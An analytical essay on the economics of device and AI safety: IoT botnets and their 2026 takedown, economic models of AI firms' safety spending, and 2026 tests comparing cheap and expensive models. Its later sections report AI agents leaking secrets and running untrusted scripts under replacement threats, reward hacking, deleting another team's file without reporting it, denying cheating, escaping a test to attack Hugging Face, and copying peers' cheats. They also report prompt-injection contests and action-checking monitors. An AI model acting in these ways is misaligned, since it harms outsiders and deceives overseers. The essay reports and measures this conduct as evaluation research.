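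The record attack of November 2025 was about 50 times the size of the one on Krebs and 31 times the size of the one on OVH. An attack's size is the number of devices multiplied by the traffic each one sends, so these ratios don't measure how much more careless makers had become. The attack on OVH used 145,000 devices, which sent about 7 megabits per second each. If two million devices took part in the November attack, each sent about 16 megabits per second. That would be about 14 times as many devices as in the OVH attack, each sending a little more than twice as much traffic.

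Far fewer devices may have taken part. XLab reported 450,000 addresses in another large attack that November. With that many devices, each would have sent about 70 megabits per second, ten times as much as in the OVH attack, and faster home connections would explain most of the growth. Krebs on Security reported in October 2025 that Aisuru was drawing most of its attack traffic from devices on American home broadband, which gives this explanation some support. Either way, the size of an attack cannot show whether the average device became less secure, which would require infection rates.

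The damage did not grow in proportion either. The Dyn attack cut many people off from Amazon and Netflix, whereas Cloudflare automatically blocked the record attack of 2025. This supports Dourado's view that protecting the targets can be cheaper than fixing the devices. But the protection was incomplete, and Peterson reported that one financial services company put its losses from Kimwolf's attacks at more than $4 million, above Sony's estimate for October 2016. Protection against floods of traffic also does not stop someone from trying stolen passwords through a household connection, and Kimwolf's main business was relaying traffic.

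### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers used by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Canadian and German authorities moved against suspected operators the same day. The four botnets together had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Court documents attributed more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru and more than 25,000 to Kimwolf. (XLab had counted 1.7 billion commands from Kimwolf in three days of November, so the two counts evidently measure different things.)

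The effect on Aisuru was immediate. Bitsight's *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* reports that researchers monitoring its attack commands saw them fall from 686 to zero overnight and stay there for three weeks. Aisuru then returned at an average of 521 commands a day, a third of its earlier rate of 1,559.

Two months after the seizures, Peterson wrote that security experts had told him Kimwolf was running again. Its control servers were now hidden behind the anonymity network Tor, and its attacks measured in single-digit terabits per second. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on 20 May on suspicion of operating the botnet, and that he faces charges in Canada and the United States. He had earlier denied any involvement. In June and July, Bitsight saw Kimwolf again searching home networks for devices with open debugging tools.

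The takedown had no clear effect on the overall number of very large attacks. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 130 attacks above one terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second, just after the seizures. The number fell to 251 in the third quarter, and Cloudflare suggested that the police action may have contributed. Perhaps it did, with a delay, but 251 is still nearly twice the number from the first quarter, before the takedown took effect. Attackers were also relying more on misused servers, so these totals do not reflect attacks from hijacked devices alone. Cloudflare still classed 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter as Mirai, a decade after the original outbreak.

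Seizing a control server does not clean infected television boxes, and Synthient could only advise owners to wipe or destroy them. Kaspersky's *Is your TV box renting out your network?* cites a security researcher who said that large online marketplaces were still openly selling the boxes in April 2026.

### Neglect, and payment for harm

The open debugging tool looks like the same kind of neglect that was behind Mirai, since a maker would have earned almost nothing by fixing it. Thin margins are a poor explanation for leaving the tool on, because the factory could have switched it off at almost no cost. The technical weakness was different, however. A unique password for each unit, which would have stopped much of Mirai, would not have protected a debugging tool that required no password.

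The preinstalled relay software was a harmful component that someone had added, probably for money, rather than a missing precaution. Suppose a box costs $45 to make and a proxy company pays the maker $6 for every box that carries its software. A maker who accepts can sell the box for $39 and break even, while an honest rival has to charge $45 for one that looks the same. Buyers who compare only prices will choose the $39 box. Price competition then rewards makers for selling access to their customers' homes, as well as discouraging spending on safety.

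These figures are invented, and the payments to box makers are an inference. Proxy companies are known to pay app developers, but Synthient and XLab did not establish what anyone received for loading the software onto boxes, or whether a factory, a brand owner or a middleman did it. Fraud alone may explain the preloaded software. Akerlof argued that brand names protect buyers, but that protection fails when a seller can drop one no-name brand and start another. Such a seller could keep the payment without lowering the price.

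The range of prices also makes it hard to blame low prices alone. A $400 box is not among the cheapest, even if free video makes it seem a bargain. The devices Kimwolf infected are a poor sample of connected devices in general, since the botnet mainly infected unofficial products with no working security. The case is good evidence that such products can remain on sale nine years after Mirai, but weak evidence that ordinary cameras or routers failed to improve over the same period.

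## Economic models of safety spending by AI firms

It is hard to tell from Mirai and Kimwolf whether competition itself makes products less safe. Expensive brands neglected security along with cheap ones, and the hypothetical maker in the first section underspent even with no rivals. Economists have begun to study the question with models of AI firms, and in one of the most detailed, competition can raise safety spending. The reasoning is sound, but only for accidents that cost the firm money.

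### One provider and several competing firms

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University describes a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several firms that compete for the same customers. The firms might be travel agencies that use the model as a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agency can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety examples.

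The companies move in this order, each looking ahead to what the others will do:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices settle at the level where buyers take all of it.

A firm's cost for each unit it sells, including the cost of accidents, is

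c = a + b/n^β.

Here n is the total amount of safety training behind the product, and a is the cost of production and of accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The extra accident cost at the basic level of training, n = 1, is b, and β sets how fast that extra cost falls as n grows. Tsoy took the shape of the formula from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors decline as its training data grows.

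With the invented values a = 0.25, b = 0.15 and β = ½, basic training gives a cost of 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Nine times as much training divides the second term by three, so the cost falls to 0.30. Raising training to 25 times the basic amount lowers the cost only to 0.28.

### How taking a rival's sales rewards safety

Suppose that there are two firms, and that each has a cost of 0.4 per unit. Money is measured so that 1 is the most a buyer would pay for a first unit. The products are close substitutes, with a substitutability of 0.8 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Tsoy's model, the first firm then sells

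q₁ = (1.2 − 2c₁ + 0.8c₂)/3.36

units per consumer, and its profit before paying for safety training is q₁². With both costs at 0.4, q₁ is 0.72/3.36 = 0.214, and each firm earns 0.046 per consumer.

If the first firm cuts its cost to 0.3 through safety training, its sales rise to 0.92/3.36 = 0.274 and its profit to 0.075. The rival's sales fall to 0.190 and its profit to 0.036, even though it has changed nothing.

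| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improves safety | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.092 |
| Only the first does | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.111 |
| Both do | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The first firm gains 0.029, about a third of which comes from its rival's profit, so a competing firm has more reason to spend on safety than the industry as a whole does. If the training costs 0.025 per consumer (another invented figure), the first firm profits by going ahead. The second firm then profits by following, since matching the improvement raises its profit from 0.036 to 0.0625 before the cost of training. After paying for the training, each firm is left with 0.0375, which is less than the 0.046 it started with, so a cartel of the two would have agreed not to do it.

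Tsoy finds that competing firms spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit, but that may not be too much for everyone else. In this example the price falls from 0.61 to 0.55, and buyers gain about 0.030 per consumer while the firms lose 0.017 between them. With three or more firms and the same substitutability, however, firms in the model spend more than would be best for firms and buyers combined. That calculation leaves out any harm the firms don't pay for.

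### Crowded markets

A cartel is only one possible comparison. Another is a firm that has its market to itself, and there the answer changes. The next table repeats the cut from 0.4 to 0.3 by one of two firms at different levels of substitutability. (The first and last rows are limiting cases.)

| Substitutability | Gain to the firm that improves safety | Loss to its rival | Net gain to both |
|---|---|---|---|
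| 0 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.012 | 0.019 |

A firm without a competitor gains the most from improving safety because it sells more units, so a saving on each unit is worth more to it. Competition weakens the incentive by reducing each firm's sales, but also strengthens it by letting a firm take sales from others. The first effect is larger when substitutability is low, and the second gradually offsets more of it as substitutability rises. Adding firms makes the first effect relatively stronger again. With five firms and a substitutability of 0.8, the firm that improves its safety gains only 0.021.

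Tsoy therefore warns that stronger competition can reduce total safety investment. Research on ordinary products suggests the same two effects. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which reviews that research, reports that competition suppresses safety research when firms must pay for it upfront, because each firm has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. When products are close substitutes, however, firms have more reason to compete on safety, perhaps excessively. The review describes the empirical evidence as mixed.

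The case of a crowded market seems more relevant to cheap agents. The developer of one of dozens of similar email assistants has few users and earns little from each, so even a safety improvement that users would notice may not earn back its cost.

### The provider's share of the benefit

Unlike a single firm's safety training, the provider's training helps every firm that uses its AI model, but it is less well targeted. In Tsoy's model, n examples from the provider are worth only as much to a firm as n^ρ of its own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is ½, the provider needs 81 units to do as much good as nine units of a firm's own data. Starting from the basic level of one unit, either the provider must add 80 units or each firm must add eight. At equal prices, the provider is the cheaper source once there are more than ten firms.

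But the provider may still spend too little, because it profits from safety only through its fees, and bargaining leaves part of the benefit with the firms. If the provider captures half of the benefit through flat subscription fees, the firms do some safety training of their own, and ρ is ½, the provider trains on only a quarter as many examples as would maximise joint profit. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately and no contract pools their money.

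When the model provider does less safety training, each firm adds more of its own, so the finished products can be just as safe, but at a higher total cost. Makers whose sales are too small to justify any training use the model as it is, so their users bear the full effect of the provider's shortfall. Many makers of cheap agents are probably in this position.

A firm that could use an open-weight model but doesn't can bargain for lower fees, and safety investment stays the same. If the firm builds on an open-weight model, Tsoy expects total investment in its product to be generally lower, because no provider is adding safety training in return for a fee.

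### How a weak rule can lower safety

Splitting the work between a provider and a product maker creates another problem, which *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines with one company of each kind. The two companies first agree how to share revenue. The provider then brings the AI model up to some level of safety, and the product maker adds to it. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

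With an equal split, each company contributes 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. Suppose a regulator now requires the product maker, but not the provider, to bring the product to at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the provider now knows that the product maker must meet it in any case. The provider can therefore contribute nothing and still collect half the revenue.

| Rule | Provider contributes | Product maker contributes | Final safety | Provider's profit | Product maker's profit |
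|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Product maker must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and product maker 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Safety falls only slightly, but the product maker loses nearly all of its profit. In the last row, where both companies must meet a minimum, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without a rule, because each had wanted the other to contribute more but could not trust a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

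Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard does not backfire in this way. In Tsoy's model, a minimum below the existing level changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety investment, although a very strict one could drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to the cost formula and to how the models treat competition and bargaining. The order of moves seems important. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so a provider that invests less in safety keeps its share. Tsoy's provider invests first and negotiates afterwards, so firms will pay less for a less safe model.

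A company choosing among models already on sale looks more like Tsoy's case, provided it can judge how safe each one is. If it can't, cutting corners on safety doesn't lower the fee, and there is again a risk of backfiring.

### When the accident hurts someone else

In the two-firm example, competition encourages safety spending only because safety training lowers the firm's own costs. Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firm money, through lost reputation or penalties. Suppose instead that the training still prevents harm of 0.1 per unit, but that strangers suffer 96% of it, as in the first section's externality example. The firm's cost then falls from 0.4 to only 0.396, and its profit rises by 0.001 instead of 0.029, so it would not spend 0.025 on the training. The maker of a hijacked camera had plenty of competitors, but preventing attacks on Dyn would not have won it any of their customers.

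In this situation, competition can even increase the profit a firm loses by being safer. Safety training is a one-off expense in the model, so it doesn't raise the cost of producing each unit, but many precautions for agents cost something every time the agent acts. Suppose a firm checks each action at a cost of 0.02 per unit, and only strangers benefit. Its profit falls by about 11%, from 0.046 to 0.041, while the profit of a rival that doesn't check rises to 0.048. A firm alone in its market would lose about 7% of its profit by checking.

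*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, is mainly about the cost of checking. Computing power keeps making it cheaper to have an agent do a task. Checking the result takes human time, and its cost is

wage × time until mistakes show ÷ the checker's experience.

Tasks that are cheap to automate are fairly safe if companies can afford to check the work, but worrying if checking is too expensive. A company will rationally use an agent for these worrying tasks without checking its work if the company's share of the expected harm is smaller than the cost of a check.

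Suppose an agent answers a customer's email for 2 cents. A person paid $30 an hour needs a minute to check the reply, which costs 50 cents. Without a check, the expected harm is $2, of which the company bears a tenth, or 20 cents. The company therefore skips the check, although it would have prevented $2 of expected harm. When an employee wrote the reply for $3, adding a check raised the cost by a sixth, but adding one to the agent's reply makes it 26 times as expensive. A company that checks its agent's work can therefore lose a price war that it would have survived when people did the work.

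*Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that if a company uses another AI model to check its agent, a checker built like the agent will tend to miss the same errors, so the company may become more confident without becoming much safer. The size of this problem depends on how often the two fail together, which the paper includes in its model but does not measure. Its broader forecast of a "Hollow Economy", in which output booms while hidden damage accumulates, also depends on several unmeasured quantities. The argument about the company's share of the harm is more persuasive because it relies on far fewer assumptions.

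### Risks that all firms share

Tsoy's model covers fairly small errors that become predictably rarer with more training. It excludes catastrophic risk, because a disaster that destroyed the whole market would not fit the formula. It also has no prize for being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) draws on models in which such a prize weakens the incentive to be careful.

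In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of the research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms find it easier to hold back when safety research moves faster, when they care more about future profits, and when the danger is greater. Greater danger has this effect because it gives the firms more to lose. The paper is about companies at the frontier of AI and contains little about makers of cheap agents.

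Shared risk also appears in a model of agents working inside ordinary firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, assumes that firms give computing capacity to agents and cannot fully control how the agents use it. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a score that the owner does not care about, such as one earned by passing tests without delivering working software. The agent therefore diverts some capacity from useful work to raising its score.

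Market prices limit this diversion. If agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less use for employees, and wages fall. Useful AI work becomes scarcer and the labour used with it becomes cheaper, so an extra unit of that work adds more to profit. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, diverting half of all capacity would reduce output by 13% but raise the value of an extra unit of useful work by 74%. Since profit is part of the agent's objective, the agent has a reason to return to useful work.

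The restraint weakens when diversion also endangers other firms. Pinter's example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which involved agents at OpenAI. In the model, more diversion raises the chance of a common loss that destroys part of everyone's income but does not affect the agents' scores. Useful work then becomes less attractive relative to chasing the score. In the same numerical example, where a common loss destroys 99% of income, diverting half of all capacity would reduce the expected reward for an extra unit of useful work by 84% instead of raising it by 74%.

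The two forces can lead to very different outcomes from the same starting point. The example has three possible equilibria, with about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity diverted. Little diversion occurs if agents expect little, but a lot can occur if they expect a lot.

To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates and obtained 12 sets. All 12 central estimates implied a single outcome, with between 1% and 7% of capacity diverted and a chance of a common loss of at most 1.3% a year. This is weak evidence because the low diversion comes almost directly from the AI models' guesses, as Pinter acknowledges, and the chance of a common loss was 68% or 83% in some of their more pessimistic scenarios.

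Pinter also finds that more checking does not always make people better off. A single firm that checks its agents more closely gets more useful work out of them at the going wage. When all firms do so, they compete for the same employees and push wages up, which makes useful AI work less profitable and undoes part of the benefit. Firms in the model check slightly too much when there is no shared risk, but when there is one, extra checking also protects other firms and can either raise or lower overall welfare. Moving some money from AI capacity to checking does raise welfare in the model, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

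Price discipline of this kind probably matters little for a free agent on someone's home computer, where there are no profits and no wage bill. Users who switch to an agent that diverts less would be a more relevant source of discipline. Pinter leaves competition between AI providers to future research.

### Data that could test the models

These models are internally consistent, but nobody has yet fitted them to the behaviour of real AI firms. Their most important assumptions can at least be tested.

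Tsoy's argument for competition requires customers to leave a firm after an accident or make the accident expensive for it in some other way. Monthly user numbers for competing agents, before and after a publicised failure, would show whether customers leave. Comparing failures that hurt users with failures that hurt outsiders would be especially useful. Erlei and colleagues designed their experiment so that a bad experience with one AI system did not help participants with later choices. A version with named sellers who could choose their own quality and prices would also show whether careful sellers benefit from their reputation.

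Testing the backfiring result would require records of a provider's safety training before and after a law that binds only product makers. The useful figure for *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is the share of agents' actions that someone checks, tracked as the price per task falls. Pinter asks for data on how much capacity agents divert and how this changes with firms' reward rules and market prices.

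Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it, but outside researchers could run one test without their cooperation. If safety spending depends mainly on who pays for an accident, an email agent should be better protected against deleting its owner's messages than against sending fraudulent ones to strangers, even where both precautions cost about the same. Researchers could measure both failure rates in the same agent, then repeat the measurement for agents at different prices. If protection for owners improves with price while protection for strangers does not, competition for customers is probably improving only the kind of safety that customers notice.

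## Tests of cheap and expensive models

Two organisations published tests in late 2026 that partly compare the safety of cheap and expensive models. AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, tested how well coding agents guarded a secret. Gray Swan, a security start-up, counted how often agents cheated at ordinary jobs. Some of the cheapest models did badly in the first test, but the two sets of results suggest that price is at best a rough guide to a model's safety, and buyers have few other ways to judge it.

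### What the models cost

Developers who build agents usually pay for a model by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than a word. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than output tokens, which it writes. Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At the low end of the market, the Chinese company DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for its open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in August 2026, according to The Batch's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Outshines Pro, The Biggest GitHub Crawl Yet*.

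An agent reads far more than it writes, because it keeps going back over files, web pages and its own earlier steps. A job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost $12 with Fable and about 17 cents with V4-Flash. (Discounts for rereading the same text lower such bills, and models differ in how many tokens they need for the same job.)

A cheap model can perform well. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave V4-Flash and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash the same score on its index of economically useful tasks. The Batch reported that the average task cost 3 cents with V4-Flash and 50 cents with Gemini.

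A low price also doesn't necessarily mean the maker spent less on safety. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three new models, in June at $1 and $6, according to Deskree's newsletter *Big Trends & Ecosystem Shifts*. That summer OpenAI cut the price by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, and attributed the cut to efficiency gains. The cut made Luna one of the cheap models, presumably without changing its behavior.

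### A secret in exchange for help

*Дешеві ШІ-моделі зливають секрети частіше за дорогі* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes AE Studio's experiment, which took place at an internal hackathon. Nine coding agents had to repair a pricing service while protecting a secret access key. They could use a forum where 24 other AI agents were talking. Someone had posted a solution there, but to get it an agent had to hand over the key and run a set-up script.

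The agents disclosed the key in 15% of 181 trials and ran the outside code in 24%. With an ordinary forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. Most agents admitted disclosing the key only when the researchers asked them directly.

The agents were less careful when the researchers threatened to replace them with another AI if they failed. Under that threat, 34% ran untrusted installation scripts, compared with 19% without it. *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls this a doubling, which slightly overstates the increase.

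The script failure is more worrying for strangers because an unknown program could use the owner's computer to attack other people, as Kimwolf did with television boxes, whereas a stolen key mainly hurts its owner. The agents failed more often on the script, but a malicious script can hurt the owner too, so the difference doesn't clearly show whether makers neglect harm to outsiders.

InternetUA reports that cheaper models tended to leak more under pressure. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had some of the highest leak rates. GPT-6.1-Sol, priced at $2 and $10 per million tokens, refused the forum's requests in all 50 of its trials.

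But it gives no separate rate for each model, and the samples are small. If the 181 trials were divided evenly among the nine agents, each would have about 20, so one extra leak would raise an agent's rate by about five percentage points. Even a model that leaks 6% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 50 trials without a leak.

### How often agents cheat

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected.

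In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The person who gave the order got the free space, but the harm fell on the other team.

| Model | Maker | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
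| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These rates are imprecise. Faisal puts the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 at 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank relative to Gemini 4 Neon is uncertain. But sampling error cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

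### Does safety follow price?

Three of the models show how much price explains. The job in the third column is the one described above, with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $12.00 | Cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | $2 / $10 | $3.00 | Refused in all 50 AE Studio trials; its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs |
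| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.14 / $0.28 | $0.17 | Among the highest leak rates in AE Studio's trials |

The cheapest model did worst, which fits the price-competition argument, but the pattern doesn't hold between the other two. Fable costs four times as much as GPT-6.1-Sol and cheated, if anything, more often than Sol's successor. The "expensive" model in the AE Studio comparison is mid-priced, so that experiment mostly compares very cheap models with moderately cheap ones.

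The effect of price is also hard to separate from the age of a model, which seems to matter a lot. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on one set of tasks early in the year. Those tasks were different, so the fall from 80% to 4.1% doesn't measure progress, but a low price is unlikely to explain the 80%.

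The maker matters as well. Gray Swan dates its reports on GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon one day apart, yet Neon cheated about seven times as often as Sol. Cheating rates among Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, so a buyer who has settled on a maker still has to choose a model carefully.

Open weights look like a risk factor, though a weaker one than the AE Studio result might suggest. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers on Gray Swan's test, but the two worst, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are closed. The best open-weight model, at 16.6%, did slightly better than Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

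Comparing models of the same age from the same maker helps isolate the effect of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is stronger than GPT-6.2 Sol, but their cheating rates differ by only 0.3 percentage points, which is far too little to be meaningful. OpenAI apparently gave both models much the same protection. That makes economic sense if safety training is mostly a one-off expense, as it is in Tsoy's model, because a company can spread the expense over many customers and reuse the work in its smaller models. A small developer that builds a cheap agent on one of those smaller models gets much of the benefit without paying for the research.

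Copying could have the opposite effect. In a letter to the US Senate, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of using about 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to clone its coding skills. Deskree described the result as a cheaper copy that has the skills but lacks the safety controls. If this is common, some cheap models are less safe because their makers copied the skills customers pay for but not the safety controls. However, this is an accusation, and it doesn't concern either of the two models that leaked so often in AE Studio's trials.

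These tests measure how often agents fail but not how much damage each failure does, so a low failure rate doesn't guarantee low harm. The agents that broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, whose models now have the best scores on Gray Swan's test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool an automatic scorer. A weak agent might cheat more often but never manage anything on that scale.

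### Resistance to attackers

The models rank differently on resistance to prompt injection. Google's newest Gemini models ranked in the middle for cheating but were among the strongest against planted instructions. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the weakest that Faisal mentions. Attackers had a 94.3% success rate against it, apparently when they had 15 attempts at each target. A model can therefore resist outside attacks well and still cheat on its own, or the reverse.

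Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. Of the 24 models in the results, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. If every attempt on a given model had the same independent chance of success, someone making 15 attempts would have about a 4% chance of breaking Terra and about an 84% chance of breaking Nemotron.

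Terra is not OpenAI's most expensive model, and in the earlier GPT-5.6 series it was the middle of three sizes and started at half the price of Sol. A smaller model from a careful maker can evidently resist attackers very well.

No model was completely safe, whatever its price. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page summarises an earlier contest in which 464 people tried more than 272,000 prompt injections against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The difference between 0.3% and 11.4% still matters a great deal to someone whose agent reads a few suspicious emails a week, but less against an attacker who can send the same email to a million agents and would capture 3,000 of them even at the lower rate.

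### What a second check costs

A developer competing on price would save money by leaving out safeguards. One of the most common safeguards is to have a second model approve each action. *你以为买的是DeepSeek Flash，到手可能是1.5 bit 缩水版* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, translates a podcast conversation in which Armin Ronacher, a core contributor to the coding tool Pi, explained that an AI model cannot run a command itself. It sends the command to the surrounding program, which can run it, refuse it, or have another model check whether it is safe. Ronacher said this check doubles the cost, because a second model has to run for every action.

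Ronacher also described a cheaper version, in which the program returns to a stored point in the conversation and asks the same model a yes-or-no question: is the action safe? The model has already processed the earlier text, and providers charge much less for rereading stored text. DeepSeek charges $0.0028 per million tokens for this, a fiftieth of its normal input price.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the design matters. Suppose an agent running on V4-Flash takes 20 actions and the checker needs 50,000 tokens of history to judge each one, for a total of a million tokens.

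| Way of checking | Added cost |
|---|---|
| A second model that rereads everything at full price | 14 cents |
| A second model that stores the history after its first reading | About 1 cent |
| The same model, with the history already stored | About 0.3 cents |

For comparison, the average task in Artificial Analysis's index cost 3 cents with V4-Flash. The most expensive check would cost almost five times that, while the cheapest would add about a tenth to the task's cost. A developer could try to save more by giving the checker less to read, but when Ronacher once asked a small model to judge commands without the surrounding conversation, its answers were random.

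The cheapest check is also the least independent, because the agent's own model does the checking and has the same blind spots. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warned about this problem. In this example, an independent check costs about a third of the price of the task. That could decide which of two email assistants wins when they compete on price, though the user would hardly notice a cent.

Even a one-cent check would easily pay for itself if it worked. If one task in 10,000 caused $500 of harm, the expected harm would be 5 cents a task, and the check would only need to prevent a fifth of it to break even. Dourado's test for a market failure requires a specific precaution of this sort, but the share of harmful actions that a checker stops is unknown.

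Safeguards also slow agents down. Ben Vinegar, the other speaker in the conversation, left an agent working overnight on a new feature, which took 12 hours. If the agent had needed a person's approval for each command, it would have stopped at the first one and waited until morning. Anthropic now lets a supervising model approve most actions in its coding agent, Claude Code. Vinegar thought this was the right decision because users click "yes" without thinking.

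A cautious agent may also finish fewer jobs. In AE Studio's experiment, an agent that protected the key had to pass up the ready-made solution and repair the service itself. A customer notices an unfinished repair immediately, but may learn of a leaked key months later or never. Developers who watch customer ratings therefore have a reason to prefer agents that finish more jobs.

### What buyers can find out

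A company choosing a model can now read Gray Swan's results for free. These results are unusual because, according to InternetUA, most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents buyers from repeating the tests.

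The results apply to models, but most people buy agents or other products that contain a model. Someone who installs a free email assistant may not know which model it uses, and its developer can later switch to a cheaper one.

Trying out an agent is a limited way to check whether it cheats. At Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate of 4.1%, a buyer who gave the model 20 tasks like Gray Swan's would have a 43% chance of seeing no cheating. At 16.6%, the lowest rate among the open-weight models, the chance would be under 3%, so a careful buyer could usually spot a bad agent. But this assumes that the buyer recognises cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for shortcuts such as skipping verification steps and working out answers from stray information near the task, which can produce work that looks exactly like honest work.

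Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the institute asked.

An agent's surroundings can also change its behaviour so much that a score for the model alone is misleading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record of work. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

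The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) found a similar problem with privacy. It simulated a month on a social network for thousands of agents, and longer social exchanges led to more privacy violations than single questions did.

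This creates an externality between agents that device makers never had to consider. If a cheap agent cheats in a workspace shared with a more careful one, the careful agent may start cheating too, so one owner's purchase can harm another owner. Vaid's experiments used leading models, so how readily cheating spreads from cheap agents to expensive ones is still untested.

### Which model is running

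A buyer who chooses a model from test results cannot be sure of getting the model that was tested. Many companies resell access to open-weight models, and a reseller can save money by compressing them. Compression, or quantisation, stores each of a model's parameters with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware, but heavy compression makes it less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which fill 284 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits each. At 3 bits they fill about 107 gigabytes, which fits on a single well-equipped machine, and at 1.5 bits about 53.

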